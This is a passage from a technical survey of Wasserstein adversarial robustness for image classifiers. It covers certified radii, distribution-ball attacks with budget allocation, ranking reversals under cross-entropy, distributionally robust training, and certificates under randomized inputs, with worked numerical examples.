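The basic method covers more flows than it needs to, including many that would make some pixels negative. Wegel and colleagues therefore offer a tighter version that allows only flows with R + Aδ ≥ 0. In one example with a linear classifier, this made the certified radius about 1.6 times as large. One could add the upper limit on pixel values in the same way, since it is also a linear constraint on the flows.

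The quality of the result depends on the verifier. A complete verifier always finds a proof when one exists. Combined with the restriction to nonnegative pixels, it would return the exact distance, in steps, to the nearest adversarial image. The experiments used FROWN, an incomplete verifier that is faster but may fail to certify a robust image.

Wegel and colleagues ran FROWN with six reference images on 100 MNIST digits. The average radius hardly changed, but the radii for individual digits differed noticeably, so they kept the largest radius for each digit. This is legitimate if every run gives a valid proof. But the variation is puzzling, because the choice of reference image should not affect the radius. With any reference, the flows for a given digit reproduce the same pixels, and a further change in the flows alters those pixels in the same way. The variation must come from FROWN's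 procedure or from numerical error, and it would be good to know which before relying on the largest value.

On a three-layer network with about 98% accuracy, the certified radii were around four times those of a smoothed classifier with similar accuracy. Some of that difference could come from units, since Wegel and colleagues measure distance in steps, while Levine and Feizi's published radii are already divided by √2. The sharper formula for the vote would also narrow the difference. Wegel and colleagues do not claim that their guarantees are better in general. FROWN works poorly on deep networks, whereas smoothing treats the network as a black box, so the proof doesn't depend on its depth or type. For a small network, direct verification looks like the better choice, and its proofs don't rely on random sampling.

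### Certificates for heartbeats

A time series is a single row of values, so its flows are unique and distance in steps equals straight-line distance. Smoothing should therefore transfer to time series without losing a factor of √2. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* applied smoothing to electrocardiograms with limited success.

With σ = 0.01, certified accuracy could reach 100% at radii below 0.01 and kept falling until the radius was about 0.1. These figures are weaker evidence than those for images, because the paper averaged only 100 noisy copies and gave no confidence level. At 95% confidence, even a perfect score on 100 copies supports a share of only about 0.97. In one dimension, the original theorem then gives a radius of at most

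$$\frac{0.01}{2\sqrt2}\,\ln\frac{0.9705}{0.0295}\approx 0.012$$

Certificates at larger radii depend on treating the average over 100 copies as the exact share, so most of the reported range has no statistical support.

The paper also reports a test of smoothing, this time with σ = 0.1, on adversarial series that had already fooled the unsmoothed networks. Smoothing recovered the correct label for some of the mildly altered series, but helped little once the transport distance exceeded 0.06. When the attack could also change individual values by up to 0.2, smoothing helped very little at any distance. The paper suggests designing a set of flows for time series.

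### What a certificate covers

Each of these certificates guarantees that the predicted label for one image stays the same, but that label may be wrong. Another image may have a much smaller radius or none. Researchers also use smoothing to bound a classifier's average accuracy when the data distribution shifts, but that requires a different proof.

For a smoothed classifier, the guarantee also has a confidence level. At 95%, each certificate has up to a 5% chance of overstating the radius because the noisy copies were unrepresentative, so we could expect up to 500 such errors among 10,000 certified images. Raising the confidence to 99.9% lowers the largest possible radius only from 0.020 to 0.018, for σ = 0.01 and 10,000 noisy copies.

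The theorem describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, but a real system uses a finite number and abstains when the vote is too close. At the edge of the certified ball, the theorem guarantees only that the leading label is at least tied for first, so a real system may abstain on an image there or occasionally return another label.

The altered image must also have the same total mass as the original. If the system rescales every image to a total of 1 before classifying it, a dimmed copy becomes identical to the original and gets the same label. Otherwise the certificate does not apply to dimmed or brightened images. The certified radii are small compared with natural changes. Shifting a digit by one pixel changes it by a Wasserstein distance about 76 times the best median radius that Levine and Feizi certified on MNIST.

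## Adversaries that shift the data distribution

A certificate for one image covers an attacker who alters that image. An attacker who can alter every image a classifier receives must also decide how much to change each one. The distribution ball describes this attacker and also covers unintended changes, such as a new camera that distorts some images more than others.

### The ball and its worst-case loss

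The ball's center is a reference distribution, usually a training or test set of N labelled images with weight 1/N each. The ground cost between a labelled image (x, y) and another (x′, y′) is

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}\lVert x-x'\rVert & \text{if } y=y'\\ \infty & \text{if } y\neq y'\end{cases}$$

The norm compares two whole images pixel by pixel. Common choices are the largest change to any pixel value and the Euclidean distance.

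The infinite transport cost of changing a label also means that distributions in the ball can differ from the reference set in what the images look like, but not in how common each label is. A stream of genuine digits with twice the reference set's share of 7s is therefore outside the ball at every radius.

With P for the reference distribution, f for the classifier and ℓ for the loss, the worst-case expected loss at order p and radius ε is

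$$R_p(\epsilon)=\sup_{Q:\ W_p(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, this is the worst-case error. Subtracting it from 1 gives the robust accuracy over the ball.

At infinite order, every image has the same limit. Bai and colleagues state this as an identity:

$$\sup_{Q:\ W_\infty(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

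The right-hand side is the usual adversarial loss under a limit on pixel changes. Robust accuracy measured in the usual way is therefore also a measure of worst-case accuracy over an infinite-order Wasserstein ball around the data distribution.

At a finite order, the adversary only has to keep an average within the limit. If w is the probability that moves from image i to an altered version x′, the constraint is

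$$\sum_i\sum_{x'}w_{i,x'}\,\lVert x_i-x'\rVert^p\ \le\ \epsilon^p$$

The adversary can move a quarter of the images by 2ε at order 2, or half of them at order 1, if it leaves the rest unchanged. A Wasserstein ball of fixed radius shrinks as the order rises, so robust accuracy at a finite order is never higher than at infinite order.

### Allocating the budget

For classification error, the adversary's problem has a simple solution once we know the distance from each image to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) call this the distance to misclassification in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*. It is zero if the classifier already gets the original image wrong.

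Moving an image by less than this distance adds no error, and moving it farther wastes budget. The adversary therefore only has to decide how much of each image's weight to move. Write d for an image's distance to misclassification, μ for its weight and v for the weight that moves. The worst-case error is the solution of

$$\max_v\ \sum_i v_i\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i d_i^{\,p}\,v_i\le\epsilon^p,\quad 0\le v_i\le\mu_i$$

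Ho-Nguyen and Wright derive this for order 1, and raising the distances and the radius to the power p extends it to other finite orders. It is a fractional knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods. Every unit of misclassified weight counts equally, so the best strategy is to take the nearest images first until the budget runs out.

Suppose five images, each with weight 0.2, are at distances 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 from misclassification, and the radius is 0.3. The table shows how much of the budget moving each whole image across the boundary uses.

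| Distance to misclassification | Cost at order 1 | Cost at order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Total budget | 0.30 | 0.09 |

At infinite order, only the first image is within 0.3 of an error, so the worst-case error is 20%.

At order 2, moving the first two images uses 0.058 of the budget and leaves 0.032. Each unit of weight moved from the third image uses one unit of budget, so the adversary can move 0.032 of that image's 0.2 weight. The worst-case error is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.032 = 0.432, or 43.2%.

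At order 1, moving the first two images uses 0.14 of the budget and leaves 0.16, enough to move 0.16 of the third image's weight. The worst-case error is therefore 56%. On the same images and at the same nominal radius, the classifier's robust accuracy is 80%, 56.8% or 44%, depending on the order.

To check that no cleverer plan does better, one can put a price t on transport. Ho-Nguyen and Wright use a duality formula from earlier work by Jose Blanchet and Karthyek Murthy, which for order p becomes

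$$\text{worst-case error}=\inf_{t>0}\Big\{\epsilon^p\,t+\sum_i\mu_i\max\big(0,\ 1-t\,d_i^{\,p}\big)\Big\}$$

Every value of the Lagrange multiplier gives an upper bound on the error. With a multiplier of 1, the bound is 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.56 for order 1 and 0.09 + 0.2 × (0.96 + 0.75) = 0.432 for order 2. The adversary's two allocations achieve exactly these errors, so both are optimal.

In this example, only the third image is split. If every image had to stay whole, the error would be 40% at both finite orders. The nearest-first strategy never has to split more than one image, so splitting matters much less in a large dataset. With 10,000 equally weighted images, splitting can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the error.

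### Which images determine the result

When the budget is too small to move one whole image, only the nearest correctly classified image matters. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that, at order 1, the worst-case error is the share of images already misclassified, plus ε divided by that image's distance. In the example, a radius of 0.03 gives 0.03/0.2, or 15%.

It follows that at very small radii the best classifier is a maximum-margin classifier. Among the classifiers with the fewest errors, it keeps the nearest correctly classified image as far from the boundary as possible. With 10,000 equally weighted images, the radius must be below a ten-thousandth of the margin for this to hold.

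At larger radii, the result depends on a whole group of nearby images. The worst-case error is at most a share ρ exactly when

$$\rho\times(\text{average distance of the nearest share }\rho\text{ of the weight})\ \ge\ \epsilon$$

This average is the conditional value-at-risk, which investors use to measure their average result in the worst cases. In the example, the nearest 56% of the weight has an average distance of about 0.536, and 0.56 × 0.536 is about 0.3.

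Making the two most distant images even safer would therefore change nothing. Increasing the nearest image's distance from 0.2 to 0.4 would reduce the worst-case error at order 1 only from 56% to 52%, because the adversary would still have enough budget to move that image. At infinite order, the same change would reduce the error from 20% to zero. An improvement to a classifier can therefore greatly reduce the error under a fixed limit per image but barely reduce it under an average limit.

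The allocation is easy to compute, but finding the exact distances to misclassification for a neural network is a hard optimization problem. Practical attacks therefore have to estimate these distances or avoid computing them.

### The Wasserstein gradient attack

Bai and colleagues work around it by using the gradient of the loss to decide how far each image should move. Their method applies at orders above 1. Let g be the size of an image's gradient, which measures how fast its loss can rise per unit of distance. For a small radius δ, the best move for image i has length

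$$s_i=\delta\left(\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[g^q\big]\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

and the worst-case loss rises by approximately δΥ. At infinite order, q is 1 and the exponent is zero, so every image moves by δ. At order 2, each image moves in proportion to its gradient. As the order approaches 1, q grows without limit and the budget concentrates on the images with the steepest loss.

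Suppose two images have gradients of size 1 and 3, and the order-2 radius is 0.1. Then Υ is √5, and the adversary moves the images by about 0.045 and 0.134. This raises the average loss by about 0.224, whereas moving both images by 0.1 would raise it by 0.2.

The attack repeats such steps and projects the altered dataset back into the distribution ball after each one. It moves each image as a single point. When the Wasserstein distance has infinite order and the limit is on the largest pixel change, the attack reduces to ordinary projected gradient descent.

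The choice of loss matters a great deal. Most attacks use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss keeps rising after the network misclassifies an image, so the attack uses some of its budget on images that are already misclassified. This does little harm when every image has its own limit, but when images share a budget, it leaves less for those the network still classifies correctly.

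Bai and colleagues therefore changed an existing loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image, it compares the correct label's score with the second-highest score and divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$-\frac{z_y-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

If the correct label scores 5 and the next two labels score 3 and 1, the loss is −0.5. It rises to zero as the correct label's lead shrinks to zero. The rectified version, ReDLR, stays at zero once the image is misclassified, so its gradient is also zero and the attack doesn't change that image any further.

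Bai and colleagues tested the attack on leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers. The table shows the average percentage of images still classified correctly. AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, uses the same limit on the size of the change for every image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Order | Largest pixel change, radius 8/255 | Euclidean distance, radius 1/2 |
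|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Infinite | 57.7 | 75.8 |
| Gradient attack with cross-entropy | 2 | 61.3 | 74.6 |
| Gradient attack with DLR | 2 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attack with ReDLR | 2 | 45.5 | 61.7 |

True robust accuracy at order 2 cannot exceed the accuracy under AutoAttack, because the order-2 ball contains every attack that AutoAttack can make. Three of the four accuracies measured with the older losses do exceed it, so those attacks were failing. With ReDLR, accuracy is 12 to 14 points lower than under AutoAttack.

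The gradient is still an imperfect guide to where the budget should go. In the five-image example, the best plan leaves the two images farthest from the boundary unchanged. A gradient attack gives every correctly classified image a share of the budget that depends on how steep its loss is. It may move a distant image only part of the way to the boundary, which uses budget without causing an error.

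### Finding close errors first

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, in its October 2026 version, splits its attack into two stages, a search for errors and an allocation of the budget among the candidates found. The paper's own search works as follows for a correctly classified image:

1. Pick the highest-scoring wrong labels: three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels.
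2. For each of them, take up to 16 steps of length ε/4 in the direction that most quickly raises its score relative to the correct label's.
3. When the network first makes an error, bisect eight times between the last correct image and the first wrong one, to find an error closer to the boundary.
4. Keep the nearest error found for any of the labels.

The second stage is a linear program that divides each image's weight among its candidates. If each image has one misclassified candidate, this is the knapsack problem, but it uses the distances found instead of the true ones. The true distances cannot be longer, so the resulting accuracy is an upper bound on the robust accuracy.

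The table gives results, again in percent, for one small residual network per dataset. The limit is on the largest pixel change, with a radius of 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 65.5 | 52.9 |
| AutoAttack, infinite order | 55.5 | 27.7 | 25.3 |
| Gradient attack alone, order 2 | 46.7 | 14.5 | 15.3 |
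| Gradient attack with optimized weights, order 2 | 31.4 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| New search with optimized weights, order 2 | 25.2 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| New search with optimized weights, order 1 | 12.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The difference between the third and fourth rows is the best evidence that the earlier attack used its budget badly. Both rows start from the gradient attack, but the fourth adds candidates from a run at four times the radius, uses bisection to move misclassified candidates closer to the original images, and then chooses which images to use the budget on. Accuracy is 6 to 15 points lower in the fourth row.

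That gain must come almost entirely from better candidates and a better choice of images. The most visible difference from earlier attacks is that an image's weight can be split between destinations, but this adds very little. The linear program has an optimal solution with at most N + 1 destinations for N images, so at most one image needs to be split. On the 10,000 CIFAR test images, splitting one image adds at most 0.01 points.

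Much of the attack's strength comes from bisection. Across four other attacks and the three datasets, adding bisected candidates lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points at orders 1 and 2. At infinite order it made little difference, except with the gradient attack, where the difference was 1 to 2 points. This makes sense because under a fixed limit per image, an error at the edge of the allowed range counts as much as a closer one, whereas under a shared budget, any distance saved on one image can be used on another. It also explains why AutoAttack is the strongest of these attacks at infinite order but provides weaker candidates than the new search at order 2.

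The new search gave the lowest order-2 accuracy on all 18 networks tested. At order 1, it did slightly worse than the gradient attack's candidates on the small CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, where those candidates reduced accuracy to zero. This is probably because the search's 16 steps of ε/4 cannot move an image more than 4ε. The limit matters little at order 2, where the whole budget is enough to move only one image in sixteen that far, but at order 1 it is enough to move one in four.

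Larger networks are more robust but show the same pattern. The strongest CIFAR-10 network was 93.7% accurate without an attack and 73.8% accurate under the best infinite-order attack tested on it. Its accuracy fell to 42.6% at order 2 and 28.5% at order 1. An ImageNet transformer went from 78.6% without an attack to 60.0% at infinite order and 16.4% at order 1.

These drops do not mean that the usual robustness figures were wrong. An attacker at order 1 or 2 can make some changes several times larger than 8/255 by leaving other images alone. Whether this threat is realistic depends on whether the attacker controls many images and cares about the overall error rate. Someone who wants one particular photograph misclassified gains nothing from leaving others unchanged, unless a large change to that photograph would go unnoticed.

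### Cross-entropy can reverse a ranking

Training needs a loss with a useful gradient, so researchers usually minimize worst-case cross-entropy instead of worst-case error. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* proves that this can favour the wrong classifier, even if one computes the worst case exactly.

Suppose there are two labels, the reference distribution is a single image, the order is 1 and the radius is 0.9. Network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on all versions of the image at a distance of less than 1, and 0.49 on all others. Network B gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 on every version.

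The adversary can move 90% of the image's weight by a distance of 1, so network A's robust accuracy is 10%. Its worst-case cross-entropy is

$$0.9\times(-\ln 0.49)+0.1\times(-\ln 0.99)\approx 0.643$$

Network B has 100% robust accuracy, but its cross-entropy is −ln 0.51, or about 0.673. Choosing the network with the lower worst-case cross-entropy therefore means choosing the one that is wrong 90% of the time.

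The theorem shows that such pairs exist at every order and every positive radius, and that the gap in robust accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 100 points. It covers cross-entropy, DLR and many other losses based on how far the correct label's score exceeds the other labels' scores. A companion theorem shows that only one kind of loss always ranks classifiers by robust accuracy. This kind of loss has no useful gradient, because for each true label it takes one value on all correct predictions and a higher value on all wrong ones. The difference between the two values must also be the same for every label.

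These existence results don't show how often rankings reverse in practice. The paper compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others, using the candidates from its own search. On the full test set, one of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the first network at all three orders. The paper also found reversals for single test images, but those images were chosen to show reversals. These results show that rankings can reverse on real data, but they are weak evidence that reversals are common.

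A low worst-case cross-entropy still limits the worst-case error. On a misclassified image, the correct label has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. The worst-case error is therefore at most the worst-case cross-entropy divided by 0.693. A worst-case cross-entropy of 0.1 would guarantee an error of at most 14.4%. Values near those of networks A and B guarantee almost nothing, which is why the ranking can be wrong there.

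### Training against the distribution ball

For linear classifiers with two labels, one can write the worst-case error at order 1 as an ordinary training objective. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b, and the distance to misclassification is the correct label's score divided by the size of w. Ho-Nguyen and Wright substitute this into the duality formula and get

$$\min_{w,b}\ \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_*+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\ 1-\max(0,\ y(w\cdot x+b))\big)\Big]$$

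where y is +1 or −1 and the asterisk marks the norm dual to the one that measures changes to the image. The expression in brackets is the ramp loss. It is 1 for every wrong prediction and falls steadily to zero as a correct prediction gains a lead. Because it never exceeds 1, a few badly mislabelled images cannot dominate training, as they can with the more common hinge loss, which has no upper limit.

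The ramp loss is not convex, so gradient methods could get stuck at a poor solution. In Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments, these methods appeared to find the best solution. Ho-Nguyen and Wright also prove that, for a class of spherically symmetric distributions, there is no other point where the methods could get stuck.

Neural networks have no such formula for the distance. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* instead extends TRADES, an established method of adversarial training that balances accuracy against stability. The original TRADES objective is

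$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\sup_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\delta}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct predictions on the original images. The second penalizes changes in the prediction when an attacker alters an image, and β sets the balance between the two. The new version replaces the fixed limit δ on each image with a budget shared across images and divided using gradients, as in the Wasserstein gradient attack.

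The method fine-tunes a network that has already been trained. In tests on a range of networks from RobustBench, this improved robustness to distributional attacks and maintained the original robustness to attacks with the same limit for every image.

The gains are promising but need a test against the two-stage attack, which lowered accuracy by 6 to 15 points more than the Wasserstein gradient attack alone. A network trained against gradient-based allocation may partly be learning to resist that way of allocating the budget. Training against projected Sinkhorn produced this kind of false robustness in the image ball. The 18 networks in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* do not include the fine-tuned ones, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain under the two-stage attack.

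Earlier work had an even weaker link between training and testing. Bai and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that papers using distribution balls to motivate their training methods tested the networks with ordinary attacks that have the same limit for every image. Such tests can show that a method helps against a familiar threat, but they don't measure robustness to shifts in the data distribution.

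### Sinkhorn methods over distributions

Sinkhorn's name also appears in work on distribution balls, which makes the two kinds of Wasserstein robustness even easier to confuse. Wong and colleagues used Sinkhorn iterations to move brightness between the pixels of one image. In Sinkhorn distributionally robust optimization, the transport plan moves probability between whole examples, and an entropy term spreads the plan out.

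*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) defines the ball with this entropy-regularized distance. In an ordinary distribution ball around N examples, the worst case may consist of as few as N + 1 points. The entropy term favours distributions that spread each example's probability over many altered versions. According to the paper, these scenarios are more reasonable and lead to less conservative decisions. This is an advantage when the shift comes from nature or from having too little data, but it is less reassuring against a deliberate attacker, who has no reason to spread the changes out.

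*Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) applied a related objective to image classification with LeNet, a small convolutional network. Sinkhorn training gave the best accuracy under each type of attack tested. Another method, whose adversary can only change the weights of existing examples, did worse than ordinary training under strong single-step gradient attacks, as might be expected, since the network never trains on altered images.

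All of these tests used ordinary attacks on individual images, so they repeat the mismatch that Bai and colleagues described. One of the attacks, projected gradient descent with a Euclidean limit, had little effect on any of the networks, even at larger radii. It took 30 steps, each one thirtieth of the radius, so it could reach the edge of the allowed range only if every step went in the same direction. A defended network's success against an attack is weak evidence of robustness if the attack barely harms an ordinarily trained network.

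Most algorithms for this problem work with its dual, which is similar to the transport penalty in the five-image example. They produce a robust classifier but give the worst-case distribution only indirectly. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) works with the distributions themselves and draws samples from them during training. Its method therefore produces both the classifier and a set of adverse examples that could help stress-test other systems. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the adversary alters images but not labels.

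*Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2026) combines the two approaches. It starts from an order-1 distribution ball with fixed labels and limits the average change over all examples. It then simplifies the problem by keeping each example whole and representing the change to each one by its own transport plan. Each plan moves mass between the coordinates of one example, which are pixels in an image.

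However, their ground cost is 2 for a move between any two different pixels, whatever the distance. In the row (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), moving 0.1 of the mass from the second pixel to either the third or the fourth costs 0.2. In the image ball, moving it to the fourth would cost twice as much as moving it to the third. With a constant ground cost, the transport cost within an image equals the sum of absolute changes in pixel values, as Bertolace and colleagues prove for images with a total mass of 1. The attack therefore belongs with the distribution ball, although its computations resemble those for the image ball.

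The extra plans are included to allow an entropy term. Without that term, the attack tends to use its budget on examples that the network already gets wrong, a problem that ReDLR also addresses. In experiments on synthetic data and MNIST, Partial Sinkhorn was stronger than the fast gradient sign method at similar budgets, especially small ones. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step and gives every image the same limit, so a comparison with the Wasserstein gradient attack or the two-stage search would be more informative.

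## Certificates for accuracy under a shifted distribution

A certificate for a distribution ball must bound the average loss or error under every distribution in the ball, including those that no attack has tried. The ball contains infinitely many distributions, so a proof cannot check them one at a time. The certificates below instead bound how fast the loss can grow as an image moves, and combine this with the ball's limit on average movement.

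### The penalized worst-case loss

Let ℓ(z) be the loss on a labelled image z, c the ground cost and γ a penalty on transport. Sinha and colleagues define the penalized worst-case loss of an image z₀ as

$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_z\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}$$

This is the highest loss an attacker can reach from z₀ after paying γ per unit of ground cost. For a reference distribution P and any distribution Q within a transport cost ρ of it,

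$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(z_0)]$$

The proof starts with a plan that moves probability from z₀ to z. The loss at z is at most the penalized loss at z₀ plus γ times the cost of the move. Averaging this inequality over the cheapest plan gives the bound, because that plan's average cost is at most ρ. Every penalty γ gives a valid bound, and for continuous losses and costs, the γ that minimizes the bound gives the exact worst-case loss.

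The penalized loss is hard to compute because a neural network's loss can have many local peaks. A search that stops at a low peak underestimates the penalized loss, which invalidates the certificate. Sinha and colleagues require the loss to be smooth, meaning that when an image moves, the gradient of its loss changes by at most L times the distance the image moves. With a squared-distance ground cost, a penalty above L guarantees that the penalized loss has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. A high penalty corresponds to a small radius, so the method suits small to moderate shifts.

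Suppose moving an image by u changes its loss to 0.2 + 0.4u + u², so L is 2, and the ground cost is u². With a penalty of 3, the penalized loss is the maximum of 0.2 + 0.4u − 2u², which is 0.22 at u = 0.1. This move has a ground cost of 0.01. At a radius of 0.01, the certificate is 3 × 0.01 + 0.22 = 0.25, which equals the loss at u = 0.1. At a radius of 0.04, the same penalty gives 0.34, while the true worst case is 0.32. The certificate is therefore exact when the radius equals the ground cost of the penalized attack, and looser at other radii.

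Networks with ReLU units are not smooth, and finding their worst perturbation is NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth alternative, the exponential linear unit. On MNIST, the penalized loss had the required shape for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, gradient ascent may have missed the maximum, so the MNIST result is strictly an estimate rather than a proof.

Even an exact certificate of this kind bounds a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, and doesn't guarantee the label of any image. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* proves that ranking reversals can occur with such losses. They remain possible when inputs are confined to a bounded ball, so limiting pixel values doesn't prevent them.

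### Noise in place of smooth units

*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) removes the restriction on the network by adding Gaussian noise to its input. If the loss is always between 0 and M, its average over noise of standard deviation σ is smooth with L = 2M/σ² for any network. For M = 1, L is 8 at σ = 0.5 and 200 at σ = 0.1. Less noise therefore requires a higher penalty, which makes the certificate useful only at smaller radii.

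The radius in Yang and colleagues' bound covers the noise as well as the deliberate change, because the ground cost includes both. With a squared Euclidean cost and σ = 0.5, the noise contributes 0.25 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or 768 in total. Changing every value by 8/255 would contribute only about 3. Yang and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss with noise is no higher than without it at the same radius, but this comparison favours the noisy classifier because the noise takes up much of the radius. Applying the bound of Sinha and colleagues to the averaged loss, and counting only the adversary's movement, would be cleaner.

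The smoothness result needs only a bounded loss, so it also covers a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. Adding noise therefore makes it possible to bound the error rate itself. Computing the bound would still require searching for the worst version of every image, averaging over many noisy copies at each step.

### A theorem for randomized inputs

Kumar and colleagues avoid this search. Their classifier draws one random version of each image x from a distribution S(x) and returns the label it predicts for that version. It doesn't take a vote over thousands of noisy copies, which the Levine and Feizi certificates for single images require.

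Let h(x, y) be 1 if the network gives image x the correct label y, and 0 otherwise. The proof allows any score between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between the predicted and true outline of an object. Averaging over the random versions gives the expected score for an image:

$$\bar h(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim S(x)}[h(x',y)]$$

The theorem needs the random versions of nearby images to overlap. Total variation, written TV, measures the lack of overlap between two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are completely separate. The condition is

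$$\mathrm{TV}\big(S(x_1),S(x_2)\big)\le\psi\big(d(x_1,x_2)\big)$$

where d is the ground cost between two images and ψ is a concave function that never decreases. Then for every distribution D̃ within an order-1 Wasserstein distance ε of D,

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{D}[\bar h(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde D}[\bar h(x,y)]\Big|\ \le\ \psi(\epsilon)$$

Accuracy therefore falls by at most ψ(ε). The theorem makes no assumption about the network, and its proof has three steps:

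1. Take a transport plan from D to D̃ with an average distance of at most ε. It never changes a label, because that would make the cost infinite.
2. For each pair of images that the plan connects, the expected scores differ by at most the total variation between their random versions, and so by at most ψ of the distance between the images.
3. Average over the plan. Because ψ is concave, the average of ψ over the distances is at most ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

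For Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance, the function is

$$\psi(t)=\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{t}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big)$$

where erf is the error function from statistics. With noise of 0.5 and a radius of 0.1, this is erf(0.0707), or about 0.080. A classifier that is 90% accurate on noisy images from the original distribution is therefore at least 82% accurate on noisy images from any distribution in the ball.

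Because the bound on the drop is concave in distance, it is largest for a given average distance when every image moves equally far. Take an average distance of 0.1. If every image moves by 0.1, the bound is 8.0 points. If half of the images move by 0.2, it is 7.9 points. If one image in twenty moves by 2, each of those images can lose up to 95 points, but the average drop is at most 4.8 points. Concentrating the movement on a few images can do far more harm to a classifier without noise, because a small move across the boundary turns a certain success into a certain error.

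The table gives the largest possible drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for several noise levels and radii.

| Radius | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 38.3 | 19.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 68.3 | 38.3 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 95.4 | 68.3 | 38.3 |

More noise reduces the possible drop in accuracy but usually also lowers the accuracy from which that drop is subtracted. The bounds also hold for Wasserstein balls of every higher order, because these lie inside the order-1 ball of the same radius.

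*Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) is the published version of the paper. The method needs only one pass through the network for each prediction. Computing a certificate from 100,000 random samples took about 25 seconds on one graphics card.

### Ground costs for colour, hue and brightness

A Euclidean ground cost assigns very large distances to many harmless changes. If the green values of a CIFAR-10 image average 0.5, halving them moves the image a distance of at least 8. At a noise level of 0.5, the Gaussian bound then allows accuracy to fall to zero.

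Kumar and colleagues solve this by choosing a family of transformations and defining the distance between two images as the size of the setting that turns one into the other, or infinity if no setting does. The noise is then a transformation from the same family with a random setting. The theorem applies only if two transformations in a row equal a single one whose setting is the sum of theirs.

For colour shifts, the setting has three numbers, one per channel. Adding 1 to a number doubles that channel's brightness, and subtracting 1 halves it. The image is then rescaled so that its brightest value is 1. The distance is the Euclidean length of the setting, so halving green moves an image a distance of at most 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10, one of the levels tested, a shift of that size can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

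Noise of 10 on this scale is so extreme that two channels typically differ by a factor of thousands, and most random versions contain essentially one channel. Kumar and colleagues also tested a simpler method that picks one channel at random, rescales it and sets the other two to zero. A colour shift has no effect on the result, so ψ is zero at every finite distance. The method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.1% at every radius.

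For hue, the distance is the angle by which every pixel's hue rotates around the colour circle. If the classifier first applies a random rotation drawn uniformly from the whole circle, an image and its hue-shifted copy produce the same distribution of randomly rotated images. The certified accuracy was 87.9%, again at every radius.

These two constant figures are less impressive than they look, because the randomization removes the information that the adversary could alter. They mainly measure how well a network can classify CIFAR-10 images without reliable colour. The randomization is still useful where colour varies a lot and matters little, but it would work badly for a task such as judging whether fruit is ripe.

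For brightness and saturation, the transformation adds the same amount to every pixel and rescales the image. Two numbers control these changes, and the distance is the sum of their absolute values. Kumar and colleagues draw both numbers uniformly at random between 0 and a, so the possible pairs fill a square of side a. Shifting this square by t along one side moves a fraction t/a of its area outside the original, so accuracy falls by at most ε/a at radius ε. With a = 12, a radius of 1 allows a drop of 8.3 points. The proof covers only shifts that add brightness or saturation.

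| Shift | What the ground cost measures | Randomization | Largest drop at radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Length of the three channel settings | Gaussian settings | erf(ε/(2√2σ)) |
| Colour | The same | One random channel | 0 |
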